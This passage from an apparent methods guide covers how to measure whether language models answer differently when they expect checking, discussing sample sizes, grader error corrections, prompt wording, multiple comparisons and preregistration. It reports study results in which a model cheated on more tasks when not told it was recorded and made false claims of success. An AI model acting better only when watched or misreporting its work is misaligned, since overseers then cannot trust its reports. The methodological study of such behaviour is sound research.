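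The saving depends on the model giving consistent answers. Gurram (2026) found in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different scores on about 15% of tasks, even at the setting that is supposed to remove most randomness. If 9% of answers got worse and 6% got better, the true difference would still be three points, but the researcher would need about 1,310 questions. She can measure this variation before the experiment by sending the same version twice. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise, but the question remains the unit of analysis because runs of the same question are correlated.

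A researcher needs even more questions to show that the gap is larger for hard questions than for easy ones. If 3.5% of answers to easy questions change in each direction, and answers to hard questions change as in the 610-question example, the researcher needs about 1,210 questions of each kind. Asking every question at both levels of schooling would reduce this number somewhat.

Many experiments on how models react to observation are far smaller. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared prompts that sounded like a test with prompts that sounded like real use. In one code-repair comparison, the model met the requirements in 8 of 19 attempts (42%) with the test-like prompt and 7 of 19 (37%) with the other. Small studies can detect effects as large as those in *Truthgate*, but a null result from 19 attempts is almost no evidence against a gap of three percentage points.

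### Graders that miss persuasive errors

If a program or model grades the answers, its own mistakes distort the results. Let sensitivity be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, which is the grader's detection rate, and let specificity be the share of right answers that it marks right. The observed error rate combines wrong answers that the grader catches with right answers that it rejects. Solving for the true error rate gives

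true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed error rate of 10% implies a true error rate of 5.9%, and almost half of the apparent errors are correct answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI graders and shows how to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which researchers have to estimate from human-labelled answers. In one example, the grader recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and marks 30% of all answers as right. Even with unlimited test answers, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to less than ten points takes about 200 labelled answers. An interval that wide would still be too wide to detect a gap of three points.

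A more serious problem arises if the grader's sensitivity differs between the groups. Weak checking may make errors more persuasive as well as more common, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and persuasive errors are more likely to fool the grader too. Suppose the true error rate is 20% when the sister will check and 23% when she cannot. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of the errors in the first group but only 75% in the second, with a specificity of 0.95 in both.

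| | Sister will check | Sister cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Rate the grader reports | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| Corrected with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 20.0% | 23.0% |

The raw scores misleadingly show the model doing slightly better when nobody can check. Using the same sensitivity for both groups does not correct this error, but makes the result look more trustworthy. Adding more questions would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

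This can happen with real graders. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where one was truly 4.8 points more accurate. Both AI graders were much better at judging the less accurate model's answers. When he corrected the scores with one shared set of grader error rates, the better model appeared to be 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A different correction method, which used separate labelled answers for each model, put the better model ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the conclusion if they differ. For the tenancy experiment, this means reporting them for each version of the user.

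Correcting each group separately takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.9 to within five points, a lawyer needs about 140 wrong answers, and must read 600 to 700 answers in each group to find them. Even then, error in the two sensitivity estimates would leave the gap between the groups uncertain by about 2.6 points in either direction. For a test with 610 paired questions, the lawyer might as well grade every answer herself, without knowing which version of the user received it.

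A grader without an answer key can also miss an effect. Gurram changed one value in an AI agent's first request to a tool, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. This raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs, as measured by a program that recomputed the right answers. A panel of three AI judges detected a rise of only 2.5 points on the same pairs, which was not significant. The judges had descriptions of the tasks but no correct values, and they marked most answers wrong with and without the change.

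People given the same descriptions were no more reliable. Gurram had three people grade 100 of the agents' runs, and they agreed closely. The program disagreed with their majority verdict in 18 cases. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the people in none, and the other two were inconclusive. Likewise, if two lawyers graded tenancy answers without looking up the current law, their close agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy.

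### Wording, repeated comparisons and changing models

Mentioning a sister who is a housing lawyer is only one way to tell a model that somebody will check its answer. If the effect disappears when a friend or a legal-aid clinic does the checking, the model was probably responding to something else in the original sentence. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether the measured effects of a user profile carry over to 45 new questions and to prompts with different wording and examples. The tenancy experiment should use many descriptions of each kind of user and report the average.

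Reporting only the most effective wording can be very misleading. Vaugrante and colleagues discuss a study that tried 11 emotional phrases, such as one telling the model that the task mattered to the user's career. The study focused on the best phrase and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the results over all 11 phrases, the improvement was 4.4% on one collection of tasks and 2.6% overall.

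A model may also recognise the experiment from published research and act out the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments with AI agents, warns that changing a scenario's details rules out word-for-word recall but not knowledge of what the experiment is supposed to show. It adds that each of its experiments compared only one familiar scenario with one new one, so a result might depend on that pair. It also lacked a control in which the agent had a name but no personality, which would have shown whether any identity at all had the same effect. In the tenancy experiment, a similar control could be a tenant who mentions an irrelevant fact, such as her sister's job as a florist.

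A researcher who tests six models on two kinds of question makes 12 comparisons. Even if no model responds to checking, she has a 46% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. *Truthgate* used Holm's method to limit this risk. The smallest of the 12 *p*-values has to be below 0.05 divided by 12, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by 11, and so on until one fails. To keep an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold, the researcher needs about 1,070 paired questions instead of 610.

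Providers can change a model during an experiment without announcing it. Researchers should therefore run the two versions of a question at nearly the same time and in random order, and report the dates and the exact model. *Truthgate* repeated 20 tasks under the ordinary instructions after testing its new sentences, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on ten of them, up from six the first time. The difference could easily be chance, but a real change would have distorted the comparison with earlier runs. The researcher later ran all 60 tasks again with and without the statement that the session was recorded, this time side by side. The model cheated on 24 tasks without the statement and six with it, so the earlier result held up.

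Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable wording or outcome afterwards. The fall from 22 cheats to eight in *Truthgate* was not a registered hypothesis, so the researcher registered predictions for three further sentences before testing them, and all three held. The paper also reports several other registered predictions that failed.

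Preregistration makes mistakes in the analysis visible, though it does not prevent them. For a later pilot, *Truthgate* had registered a rule that a larger study would go ahead if the model tampered with the record of its work or made at least three false claims of success. The scoring program found no tampering and two false claims, so the rule was to stop. The researcher then found and fixed two faults in the program, and the new version counted five false claims, all of which the model had corrected before it finished. The paper reports the decision to stop as its result and the new count separately, as an analysis done after the fact.
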